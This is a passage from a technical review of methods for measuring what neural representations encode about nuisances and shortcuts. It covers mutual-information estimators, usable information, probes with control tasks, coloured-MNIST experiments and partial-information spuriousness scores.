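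They find that no method is best in every setting. Nearest neighbours do best in few dimensions, critics do best on good embeddings when the mutual information is low, and diffusion estimators do best when there is a lot of both information and data. Their comparison between families also makes the estimators look better than they would in practice, because for each test it uses whichever member of a family came closest to the true value, a choice that nobody can make with real data.

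Estimating the information about a hospital in a network's last layer is one of the easier cases, because it involves only a few bits in an embedding of several hundred dimensions. But the errors may still be too large to detect a shortcut. On the 512-dimensional embeddings, the critics were off by 0.02 to 0.05 nats (0.03 to 0.07 bits) whenever the true information was above zero. In the shape-and-colour example, the instability of colour between the two training environments was only 0.014 bits. The errors were close to zero when the true information was zero, so very small values may be easier to measure than these figures suggest, but the benchmark has no test at that scale.

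### Dependence with a low-dimensional structure

The formal limits do not rule out methods that make assumptions about the data. Abdelaleem and colleagues assume that A and B may have many components but depend on each other through only a few hidden ones. The number of samples needed should then depend on the number of hidden components, since a critic has to learn only the part of each variable that is informative about the other.

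In their main test, ten pairs of correlated normal variables share 4 bits of information. Two random networks with fixed weights turn each side into 500 nonlinear components. The critic compresses each side into an embedding of adjustable size and scores a pair by the dot product of the two embeddings. The procedure around it has four steps:

1. Train the critic and track the estimate on a held-out batch of 128 pairs. Stop where this estimate peaks, and record the estimate on the training data at that point.
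2. Split the data into 2, 3 and up to 10 equal parts, and repeat the estimate on each part.
3. Enlarge the embedding until the estimates stop rising.
4. Plot the estimates against the number of parts. If they lie on a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data, and report the result with an interval. Otherwise, report that estimation failed.

Abdelaleem and colleagues report the training value at the stopping point, although machine-learning practice is to report results on held-out data. They argue that the held-out value is too low on average if the critic is close to the best possible one, and that the training value is closer to the true mutual information. The reported number is therefore not a lower bound, though it never significantly exceeded the true value in their experiments.

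With 256 samples, fewer than the components on either side, the procedure gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits for a true value of 4. With 16,384 samples it gave 3.7 ± 0.1, an interval that excludes the true value. Other methods did much worse on the larger dataset, where MINDE-C gave 131 bits and MINDE-J gave 412. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits across both sample sizes. MINDE had been the most accurate method on Foresti and colleagues' high-dimensional normal data, but every dimension of that data carried information. Here 500 components share 4 bits, and a diffusion model has to learn the whole distribution to find them.

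The method relies on the dependence being low-dimensional. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden dimensions, the procedure recovered only part of the information, even from around 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden dimensions, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. For a simplified normal model, they calculate that the number of samples needed to detect any dependence grows as the square of the hidden dimension divided by the information. A representation's dependence on the hospital may well be low-dimensional, because there are only a few hospitals. But its dependence on the input generally is not, because every component of Z is a function of X. The method therefore makes I(Z;E) easier to estimate but helps little with estimating I(Z;X).

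Results on real images were mixed. For pairs of distorted digits that shared only their label, 16,384 samples gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of 3.32. For CIFAR-10 photographs, estimates from a critic that learned from raw pixels were still rising at about 100,000 samples, but a critic that used features from a pre-trained network quickly settled at about 3 bits. Prior training can replace much of the data, as it did in Foresti and colleagues' tests.

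Abdelaleem and colleagues check whether the points lie on a straight line by fitting a quadratic curve and comparing its squared term with its linear term. If the ratio is above 0.1, they drop the estimates from the smallest parts and fit again. They declare failure if too few points remain. This check can miss serious errors. On the 256 samples, the curve for another estimator, GAN-DIME, passed even though the result was 1.14 ± 0.15 bits instead of 4. They therefore added a second check, for points that lie systematically below the line.

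A critic that is too simple can also give a straight line that leads to the wrong value, as Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge. In one standard test, which twists three-dimensional normal data into spirals, the true value is 1.02 nats. Their procedure gave 0.69 ± 0.04 with a critic 16 units wide, and the curvature check did not detect the error. A critic 256 units wide gave 0.99 ± 0.05. A user who did not know the true value would have found the error only by trying the wider critic.

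## Measuring only what a classifier can read out

A critic that is too narrow underestimates mutual information because it cannot detect all the dependence between two variables. Similarly, the classifier at the end of a network, often a single linear layer, can use only part of the information in its representation Z. Mutual information does not reflect this limit, because it stays the same under any invertible scrambling of Z. An alternative is to count only the information that a specified family of classifiers can extract.

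### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of classifiers, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing Z. The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

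V must include classifiers that ignore Z, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible classifier, usable information equals I(Z;Y). Most families used for classification can output any fixed set of label probabilities, so for them H_V(Y) equals H(Y) and usable information cannot exceed I(Z;Y).

Suppose a network uses two units to store a colour C, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first unit is a coin toss unrelated to the colour, perhaps taken from noise in the image. The second is 1 when the first unit differs from C and 0 otherwise. Together the units determine the colour, so I(Z;C) is 1 bit. But a logistic regression, which can only add up weighted units, does no better than guessing, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. If the next layer also computes the product of the two units, a linear classifier can recover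 the colour, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

Processing can therefore create usable information, although the data processing inequality means it cannot create mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' example of decryption, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information about the sender's plans, but a language classifier can use only the plain text. They also tested videos of digits that move deterministically, in which every pair of frames has the same mutual information. Measuring usable information with a neural network as the family still let them recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

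Usable information is also easier to estimate, because it requires only the best loss within V. If the log probabilities are bounded and V is not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. But the value depends on the chosen family as well as the representation. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman et al., 2021) reports that networks encode meaningful but irrelevant information early in training and later discard it. Usable information can also fall because the network has made a feature harder to read without removing it.

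### A bottleneck for a chosen family

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, redefine the goals of the information bottleneck in terms of usable information. A representation is V-sufficient if no other representation gives V more usable information about the label. It is also V-minimal if members of V cannot tell examples of the same class apart. To measure this, Dubois and colleagues give the examples within each class arbitrary labels and average the usable information about those labels over all possible assignments. The method minimises

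−I_V(Z→Y) + β · I_V(Z→arbitrary labels within each class)

In practice, one encoder feeds several classifier heads. One head is trained to predict the true label, and three or four others are trained to predict fixed random labels within each class. Reversing the gradients from these other heads trains the encoder to prevent them from predicting those labels.

The guarantee assumes that the input determines the label. If Z is then V-sufficient and V-minimal, every classifier in V with the lowest possible training loss also has the lowest achievable expected test loss. No classifier in V can treat a test example differently from a training example of the same class, so none can overfit. But the theorem also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. If colour matched the label in every training image, a representation containing only colour would be V-sufficient and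 V-minimal, but its classifier would fail if the colours were flipped in the test images.

In the main experiment, Dubois and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 photographs, froze it, and searched for a classifier that fitted the training data but did as badly as possible on the test data. The table gives test log loss for this worst classifier and for the average case. The variational information bottleneck is a standard approximation to penalising I(Z;X).

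| How the encoder was trained | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck, family smaller than V | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Decodable bottleneck, family larger than V | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| Decodable bottleneck, family V | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a log loss of 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), so without regularisation even the average case was worse than guessing. The decodable bottleneck did best when its family matched the classifier's. The setting deliberately resembled the theory, with no implicit regularisers such as a large learning rate. In ordinary classifier training, the method did slightly worse than dropout.

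Dubois and colleagues also overlaid handwritten digits on the photographs as a distraction. Raising β made the digits harder to recover from Z, even though the training objective had no term for them. In a separate comparison of 562 convolutional networks, the usable information within classes had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the gap between training and test accuracy. The best of four existing measures had a correlation of 0.39 on the same networks, although its correlation was 0.48 in an earlier study. All of these accuracies were measured on data from the training distribution.

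### A lower bound from a probe

When a nuisance has only a few values, ordinary mutual information is also much easier to bound. Let a probe assign probabilities q(n|z) to the values of a nuisance N. Its average log loss on new data is

loss = H(N|Z) + average of D(p(n|z) ‖ q(n|z))

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz with this way of splitting a probe's loss. The divergence cannot be negative, so the loss is at least H(N|Z). Subtracting both from H(N) gives

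I(Z;N) ≥ H(N) − loss

*Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis* (Bouvier, Very et al., 2019) uses this bound to measure how much the text of a review reveals about the product.

With five hospitals, H(N) is at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, which it reaches when they contribute equally. In that case, a probe loss of 0.50 bits per image means the representation carries at least 1.82 bits about the hospital. Most software reports the loss in nats, so it has to be converted to bits first. A loss above 2.32 bits makes the bound negative and therefore useless. This can happen even with a probe that is usually right, if it is far too confident when it is wrong.

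Fano's inequality gives a similar bound when only the accuracy is available. For K equally common values and an error rate e,

I(Z;N) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e · log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. De Jong and colleagues' probe identified the medical centre out of five for 99.3% of images. If the centres were equally common, the representation carried at least 2.25 of the possible 2.32 bits. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion for a probe that picks the right answer out of about 50 candidates with 73.9% accuracy, and obtains 2.32 nats.

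If the probe never gives a hospital a probability below 1%, its loss on any image is at most 6.64 bits. By a standard inequality for bounded averages, a modest sample of 10,000 independent test images is then enough to certify the bound to within 0.08 bits with 95% confidence. Patches from the same slide are not independent, so the probe should not be trained on the test slides. No comparable procedure exists for I(Z;X), because we can estimate the entropy of the hospital by counting images, but not the entropy of the images.

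A probe that sees only Z tests marginal invariance. On the shape-only representation in the shape-and-colour example, the best probe for colour has a loss of 0.881 bits, which recovers the 0.119 bits that shape and colour share through the label. Giving the probe the label as a second input yields the conditional version:

I(Z;N|Y) ≥ H(N|Y) − loss of a probe that sees Z and Y

Here H(C|Y) is 0.469 bits, and no probe that uses shape and label can achieve a lower loss, so the bound is zero, as it should be for a conditionally invariant representation.

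### Why a failed probe proves little

A low loss on new data proves that the representation contains information about the nuisance. A high loss may mean that the information is absent or that the probe's probabilities are far from the true ones. In the two-unit example, a linear probe has a loss of 1 bit and gives a bound of zero, although the true information is 1 bit. Failure of the strongest available probe is therefore evidence of invariance, but not proof. Proving invariance would require an upper bound on I(Z;N), and so a proof that no classifier could do better.

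This matters for methods that train an encoder so that a probe fails. Xu and colleagues trained representations on three fairness datasets so that one family of networks could not recover a sensitive attribute, such as gender, though other families could often recover more of it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. In 5 of 72 model-task combinations, a probe with a hidden layer found information that linear readouts had missed.

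A linear probe is not always enough, even if the model's own final classifier is linear. In the two-unit example, a linear classifier can be chosen that answers "yes" only when both units are on. It answers "yes" half the time when the colour is 0 and never when the colour is 1. Its answers therefore depend on the colour, although no linear probe can read the colour from the same units. For this reason, it would be worth probing the model's outputs as well.

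Accuracy can also miss information that the log loss would reveal. Bouvier and colleagues trained a text classifier to judge whether Amazon and Yelp reviews were positive, using 50 products per dataset. When product and sentiment were correlated in the training set, the classifier was less accurate on test reviews where they were independent. Yet a probe trained to predict the product was less than two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common product. They conclude that an invariant representation, as judged by such a probe, does not guarantee an invariant model.

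The probe's low accuracy is weak evidence that the representation was invariant. Suppose the 50 products are equally common, and half have 90% positive reviews while the other half have 90% negative ones. A representation that encodes only the sentiment carries 0.531 bits of information about the product. But the best accuracy at naming the product rises only from 2% to 3.6%, because 25 products are tied as the most likely. When a nuisance has many values, log loss is a better test than accuracy.

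In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use the symmetries of a network's last layer to derive how flexible a probe should be. Under mild conditions, two networks with identical output scores have last-layer representations that differ only by an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift). Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should give the same result on both networks. They prove that, if the probes form a finite-dimensional linear space, the only nonzero families with this property consist of all polynomials up to some degree.

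A degree-1 probe is linear. A degree-2 probe also uses products of units, so it would recover the colour in the two-unit example. With 512 units, however, a full degree-2 probe has 131,841 coefficients per output, compared with 513 for a linear one, so Lee and Kondor use a restricted version. On a task that required comparing words in a sentence, it beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, the probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one. Their argument helps in choosing probes that do not depend on arbitrary coordinates, but when probes of a given degree fail, probes of a higher degree might still succeed.

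### Discounting what the probe itself learns

When a probe succeeds, it is still unclear how much of the success is due to the probe rather than the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation encodes its input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Such a probe proves that the information is present, but not that the representation has organised it in a way that a simpler classifier could use.

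Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a *control task*. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they give each word in the vocabulary one random tag, used everywhere the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

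| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly any assignment. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, and a probe can then use the word to look up the tag.

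A similar control for hospitals would assign each slide to a random "hospital". If a probe did almost as well on these assignments as on the real ones, it would probably be recognising individual slides. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) introduces a control suited to conditional questions. It shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position in a model's written reasoning, so the control probe can still use position but nothing else. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels. Shuffling hospital labels among images with the same diagnosis would test whether a probe reads more than the diagnosis.

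*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. The task's random tags depend on the identity of the word, which the representation encodes, so the representation also contributes to the score. A probe based on prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite.

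Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the probe's effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. How many bits must she send for Bob to know the labels too? In the *online code*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
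2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next block, which costs as many bits as the probe's total log loss on it.
4. They retrain on everything sent and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time, until Bob has all the labels.

If the representation has a simple relation to the labels, the probe learns it from few examples and the code is short. The probe encodes each block before training on it, so the expected code length L for n labels also gives a bound, I(Z;N) ≥ H(N) − L/n. This bound is usually lower than the one from the final probe, because L includes the extra code length incurred while the probe is still learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) identifies this extra length with the area between the learning curve and the loss the probe eventually reaches.

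Code length corrected a misleading accuracy comparison in ELMo's word-embedding layer, which ignores context. A probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the code was always shorter for the real ones. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In a second tagging experiment, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for one with random weights above the embedding layer, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

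*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the two methods by requiring a probe to compress the real labels but not the control labels.

Neither method accounts for changes in the data, which can alter a probe's score even if the representation is just as good. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score achievable from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best achievable from the whole input. Garg tested this on small transformers that estimate an effect from several noisy studies. To weight the studies properly, a model must infer how much the true effect varies between them.

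The probe predicted the studies' combined precision and was scored by the share of variance it explained. The floor used only the studies' reported sampling variances.

| | Floor | Probe score | Ceiling | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| After the shift | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third because the data had become less informative about the target. The share of the gap recovered did not fall, yet the model's predictions got worse. In distribution, the model's error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows how much the true effect varies between studies. After the shift, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's error. Part of this increase may reflect the greater difficulty of inferring that variation, but none of it showed up in the corrected probe score.

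## Experiments with planted nuisances

When a probe fails to find a nuisance in a representation, either the nuisance is absent or the probe is too weak. Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by adding the nuisance to the data themselves. They then know its value for every input, can produce as many examples as they need, and can choose whether it is independent of the label or a shortcut. Experimenters can also calculate the information terms exactly if the nuisance and the useful features take only a few values.

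### Occluded digits

Achille and Soatto planted a nuisance independent of the label, the kind their theorem covers. They placed ten 4 × 4 pixel squares at random positions on images of handwritten digits, and N is the pattern of squares. They trained a series of digit classifiers with noise in most of the weights and a penalty of β times the information in the weights. Their theory predicts that a larger β leaves less information about N in the representation Z, here the 9,408 activations of the last convolutional layer before classification.

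Knowing N does not make I(Z;N) easy to calculate, because Z has so many components. Achille and Soatto estimated it with a discriminator, a kind of critic that receives a representation z and a pattern n. It learns from matching and shuffled pairs, and its output D is the probability that a pair is shuffled. The best possible discriminator gives

D*(z,n) = p(z) / [p(z) + p(z|n)]

and therefore log₂ [(1 − D*)/D*] = log₂ [p(z|n)/p(z)]. The average of this log ratio over matching pairs is I(Z;N).

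As β rose, the estimate of I(Z;N) fell, while I(Z;Y) stayed constant at the level of I(X;Y). Measuring I(Z;Y) matters because a representation that had lost all information about the input would also be invariant to the nuisance. The estimates of I(Z;N) lay below the theoretical upper bound and followed a similar curve.

Achille and Soatto warn that the method offers "no guarantees on the quality of the approximation". An imperfect discriminator can push the estimate up or down, because this average, unlike MINE's formula, is not a lower bound. If every square lies wholly inside the 28 × 28 image, it has 625 possible positions, and a pattern of ten squares has an entropy of about 71 bits, far more than critics can measure reliably. The downward trend is more trustworthy than any single value, though it could arise partly because noisier weights make the pattern harder for the discriminator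 to detect. The experiment measured only invariance and did not test whether the more invariant classifiers would do better on digits with, say, larger squares.

### Three versions of the coloured digits

Shortcuts need a separate test because the theorem does not apply to them. Federici and colleagues built one from Colored MNIST (CMNIST), in which the environment affects only the colour. They made two variants with the same colour probabilities. In d-CMNIST, the environment also changes which digits are common, as if one hospital saw a different mix of tumour subtypes. In y-CMNIST, it also changes which label is common, as if one hospital sent more malignant samples.

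| Dataset | Environment affects | Share of digits 0–4 (training 1, training 2, test) | Share of label 0 (training 1, training 2, test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Colour | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| d-CMNIST | Colour and digit | 60%, 20%, 50% | 55%, 35%, 50% |
| y-CMNIST | Colour and label | 55%, 35%, 50% | 60%, 20%, 50% |

For CMNIST and d-CMNIST, Federici and colleagues drew the digit first and then a label that matched the digit's group (0–4 or 5–9) 75% of the time. For y-CMNIST, they drew the label first and then a digit from the matching group 75% of the time. In d-CMNIST and y-CMNIST, the first environment supplies three quarters of the training data, which keeps labels and digit groups evenly split overall.

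These datasets allow exact calculation because anyone can read the digit and colour off a picture, and once these are known, the handwriting provides no further information about the label or the environment. The 20 combinations of digit and colour can therefore replace the picture in every information term that involves the label and the environment.

The next table gives the exact values in bits, converted from nats. The first three information columns refer to the two training environments, and the last compares training with test.

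| Dataset | Z | Marginal invariance, I(Z;E) | Predictive stability, I(Y;E\|Z) | Conditional invariance, I(Z;E\|Y) | Concept shift, I(Y;T\|Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Colour | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.408 |
| CMNIST | Digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CMNIST | Both | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.316 |
| d-CMNIST | Colour | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.441 |
| d-CMNIST | Digit | 0.091 | 0 | 0.069 | 0 |
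| d-CMNIST | Both | 0.093 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.343 |
| y-CMNIST | Colour | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.441 |
| y-CMNIST | Digit | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| y-CMNIST | Both | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.343 |

(For colour on d-CMNIST, the paper prints a value of I(Z;E) ten times smaller. The 0.009 here follows from the dataset's probabilities and agrees with the chain rule.)

The digit has no concept shift in any of the three datasets, so a useful criterion should rank it above colour. On CMNIST, predictive stability and conditional invariance both do, while marginal invariance gives both features a perfect score. On d-CMNIST, only predictive stability ranks the digit above colour. The digit's penalty is about six times the colour's under conditional invariance and about ten times under marginal invariance. On y-CMNIST, predictive stability scores colour slightly better than the digit, and the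 digit satisfies only conditional invariance.

No representation is predictively stable on y-CMNIST. The label and the environment share 0.091 bits, so by the chain rule a stable representation would have to carry at least that much information about the environment, but the whole image carries only 0.048 bits.

On y-CMNIST, conditional invariance differs by only 0.010 bits between the good feature (digit) and the bad one (colour), although the resulting concept shift is 0.441 bits. The 0.010-bit difference is smaller than the critics' errors on good embeddings in Foresti and colleagues' benchmark, so anyone estimating these terms from a network's activations could easily rank the two features in the wrong order.

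### What the criteria do when enforced exactly

Federici and colleagues next trained encoders on the exact information terms. Each encoder was a table of probabilities for assigning each of the 20 combinations to one of 64 codes. They optimised a new table for each penalty weight, with weights up to a million for the three criteria that use the environment, and recorded the training and test log loss.

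The test log loss of some simple classifiers can be calculated from the probabilities of CMNIST. A classifier that uses only the digit has a loss of 0.81 bits, and one that ignores the picture has a loss of 1 bit. The classifier that uses the whole picture and has the lowest training loss has a test loss of 1.99 bits, and one that uses only the colour has a test loss of 2.49 bits. Strong penalties should therefore reduce a model's test loss from about 2 bits towards 0.81, and a model whose loss stops at 1 bit has only stopped using the picture.

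On CMNIST, both predictive stability and conditional invariance reduced the test loss and kept more information than a constant representation. On d-CMNIST, predictive stability worked, but conditional invariance failed because the digit depends on the environment even among images with the same label. Marginal invariance brought no improvement either. On y-CMNIST, only conditional invariance removed the classifier's error on the representation without discarding the whole image.

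A researcher who tried only one of the two variants would have reached a clear but misleading conclusion about which criterion is best. Both variants use the same test distribution and colours, and the digit predicts the label equally well in both. They differ in whether the environment acts on the digit or on the label.

### Trained networks against their criteria

Real applications have no table of 20 combinations, so researchers train networks with penalties that approximate the criteria. Federici and colleagues compared five such methods on the pictures themselves:

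- VIB, the variational information bottleneck, approximates the penalty on I(X;Z).
- DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network, aims at marginal invariance. A discriminator learns to predict the environment from Z, and the encoder learns to prevent it.
- CDANN, the conditional version, aims at conditional invariance by also giving the discriminator the label.
- IRM, invariant risk minimisation, aims at predictive stability.
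- VREx, variance-based risk extrapolation, penalises differences in loss between environments. Its design draws on both predictive stability and marginal invariance.

All five methods used the same encoder and classifier. Each network trained for 3,000 steps without a penalty, then for 22,000 more with a penalty that grew steadily. Each method had three runs.

On CMNIST, most of the methods closely followed the path of the exact criterion as the penalty grew. VIB did not, because the bottleneck does not specify whether to discard colour, digit or handwriting first, and the network's architecture influenced the order. On d-CMNIST, DANN and CDANN followed their criteria closely but did no better than VIB, which uses no information about environments. IRM ended far from the good solution that exact predictive stability reaches. On y-CMNIST, CDANN had difficulty reducing the test loss, although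 its criterion is the right one for that dataset. VREx had a better trade-off between training and test loss than VIB on both variants.

A poor result after training can therefore mean either that the goal was wrong or that training did not achieve it. CDANN failed on d-CMNIST because it came close to conditional invariance, which is the wrong goal there. Conditional invariance was the right goal on y-CMNIST, but CDANN failed because training did not achieve it. Test loss alone does not distinguish these cases. The exact calculation could distinguish them in these experiments, but no such calculation is available for a network trained on tissue images.

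The causes of the failed approximations are partly known. IRM replaces predictive stability with a weaker condition that some unstable representations also satisfy, so training can stop at one of those. Its penalty also uses the gradient of the loss, which quickly became too small to change the encoder as the penalty weight grew. Federici and colleagues used batches of 4,096 images for IRM and VREx, and 256 for the other methods, because IRM and VREx were unstable with small batches. The larger batches made the gradient less noisy but no larger. Federici and colleagues could not determine which of the two problems was decisive.

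DANN and CDANN depend on how well the discriminator adapts to changes in the encoder. Federici and colleagues trained it for 64 steps after every encoder update and found that fewer steps made the results worse and less stable. If an undertrained discriminator can't identify the environment, the representation may still contain information about it, just as it may when a probe fails. More discriminator steps help, but training time grows in proportion.

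Replacing the fully connected encoder with a convolutional one gave consistent results, so the failures are probably not specific to one architecture. They may still depend on tuning, because the penalties grew on a fixed schedule chosen for stability, and IRM might not fail under every other schedule.

### Scoring a dataset before training

All the measurements so far require a trained encoder. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) tried to score the dataset instead, to recognise a dangerous shortcut without spending hours training a model. They described this in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, a later version, also describes the method as one to apply "preemptively".

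Partial information decomposition splits the information that two variables provide about a third. For a label Y, a background B and a foreground F,

I(Y;B,F) = Uni(Y:B|F) + Uni(Y:F|B) + Red(Y:B,F) + Syn(Y:B,F)

*Unique* information is available from only one of the two variables, *redundant* information from either, and *synergistic* information only from both together. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with three coin tosses. One variable contains the first toss, the second toss and an encrypted copy of the third. The other contains the second toss and the key. Each toss is 1 bit of information, and the first is unique, the second redundant and the third synergistic.

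The ordinary information terms do not determine this split, so it needs a further definition. Halder and colleagues adopt one by Bertschinger and others:

Uni(Y:B|F) = min over Q of I_Q(Y;B|F)

Here Q ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the label's relation to the background and its relation to the foreground. The other terms follow from I(Y;B) = Uni(Y:B|F) + Red(Y:B,F). Halder and colleagues prove that the unique information in the background is zero exactly when adding noise to the foreground can reproduce the background's relation to the label.

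Shape has no unique information in the shape-and-colour example under this rule, because colour is the more accurate clue in training and adding noise to it can produce a clue exactly as accurate as shape. All 0.189 bits of shape's information are therefore redundant, colour has 0.531 − 0.189 = 0.342 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.070 bits are synergy. A score based on unique information would correctly identify colour as the feature a model is likely to prefer.

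For images, Halder and colleagues first separate the foreground from the background. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, then assigns each part to one of a few clusters. They count how often each pair of clusters occurs with each label and compute the unique information by convex optimisation.

Halder and colleagues applied this to two image datasets. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds, mostly against a matching background. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a water bird on land. Dominoes places a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and the task is to name the vehicle. In version 1.0 the digit matches the vehicle in 75% of the training images, and version 2.0 has different proportions. They also removed the link between background and label by resampling to balance the groups, superimposing two opposing backgrounds,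 or joining half of one background to half of the other. For every version they fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 network and measured its accuracy on the group with the fewest training images, which they call worst-group accuracy.

Each cell gives the unique information in the background, in bits, and then the worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Original | Balanced | Superimposed backgrounds | Joined backgrounds |
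|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167; 29.8% | 0.0001; 86.6% | 0.0001; 89.9% | 0.0001; 93.0% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173; 90.7% | 0.0002; 91.4% | <0.0001; 94.7% | <0.0001; 96.5% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562; 79.8% | 0.246; 86.9% | <0.0001; 85.5% | <0.0001; 87.4% |

Within each dataset, the original version has the highest score and the lowest accuracy. After balancing, maps of the image regions that influenced the networks also showed less weight on the background and more on the foreground. But the interventions were designed to break the link between background and label, so almost any measure of that link would have fallen. A lower score also does not always come with higher accuracy. On Dominoes 2.0, the superimposed version has a far lower score than the balanced one but slightly lower accuracy.

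Across datasets, the score predicts worst-group accuracy poorly. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have nearly the same score, but their worst-group accuracies are 29.8% and 90.7%. The estimator may be part of the reason. Based on the group sizes, the background type in Waterbirds carries 0.538 bits about the bird, but the estimated unique and redundant information add up to only 0.173 bits. The estimate is close for Dominoes 1.0 (0.188 bits, against 0.189 from the group sizes) but too high for Dominoes 2.0 (0.591 bits, against 0.247 from the listed group sizes).

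The clusters also lose nearly all of the foreground's information about the label. The bird determines the label, whose entropy in Waterbirds is 0.782 bits, but the foreground clusters provide only 0.006 bits about it. This loss makes the score positive. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, prove that a spurious feature has no unique information if the core feature fully determines the label, although it may have plenty of redundant information. An exact calculation on the actual foreground of Waterbirds or Dominoes would therefore give a score of zero, whatever the background. The reported scores instead compare what coarse summaries of the foreground and background reveal about the label, which is a different quantity from the one defined, though it may well be relevant to what a network learns first.

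The same 2025 paper uses redundant information in training. Its method splits a graph, such as a molecule, into a core part and a spurious part, and rewards label information that both parts share. On graphs made from coloured digits, it reached 69.0% accuracy out of distribution, compared with 20.8% for ordinary training. The best earlier method had already reached 68.95%, so this result is weak evidence that the redundancy term helps.

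Halder and colleagues state two limits of the original score. It requires someone to divide each image into core and spurious features, which is not always straightforward. Also, a small change in the dataset can greatly alter the estimated values.

### Nuisances that nobody planted

A planted nuisance is known, its value is recorded, and the experimenter can remove it without changing the rest of the image. Tissue images come with no complete list of nuisances. Staining is one known difference between hospitals, but a network may pick up others that nobody has recorded. Even with a complete list, exact calculation would soon become impractical as the number of nuisances grew. Adding ten two-valued nuisances to the 20 combinations of digit and colour would give 20,480 combinations, many of which would never occur in a typical training set.

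Missing combinations of label and nuisance are a problem even when there is only one nuisance. Federici and colleagues describe a classifier for cows and camels whose training images show every cow on grass and every camel on sand. The background is then as informative about the label as the animal is. If Z encodes the background, I(Y;E|Z) and I(Z;E|Y) are both zero, so no penalty weight would remove it. In the coloured digits, the experimenters avoided this by giving the two training environments different rates of mismatch between colour and label.

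Natural nuisances can also be evidence for the label. Colored MNIST adds colour artificially, so removing the colour leaves the digit intact. When hospitals see different subtypes of a tumour, the differences between hospitals cannot be cleanly separated from the evidence for the label. Researchers also don't know in advance whether such data resemble d-CMNIST or y-CMNIST, which call for different criteria. Federici and colleagues suggest that accurate estimates of the error terms could help discover the causal structure, but they acknowledge that these terms are hard to estimate on real datasets.

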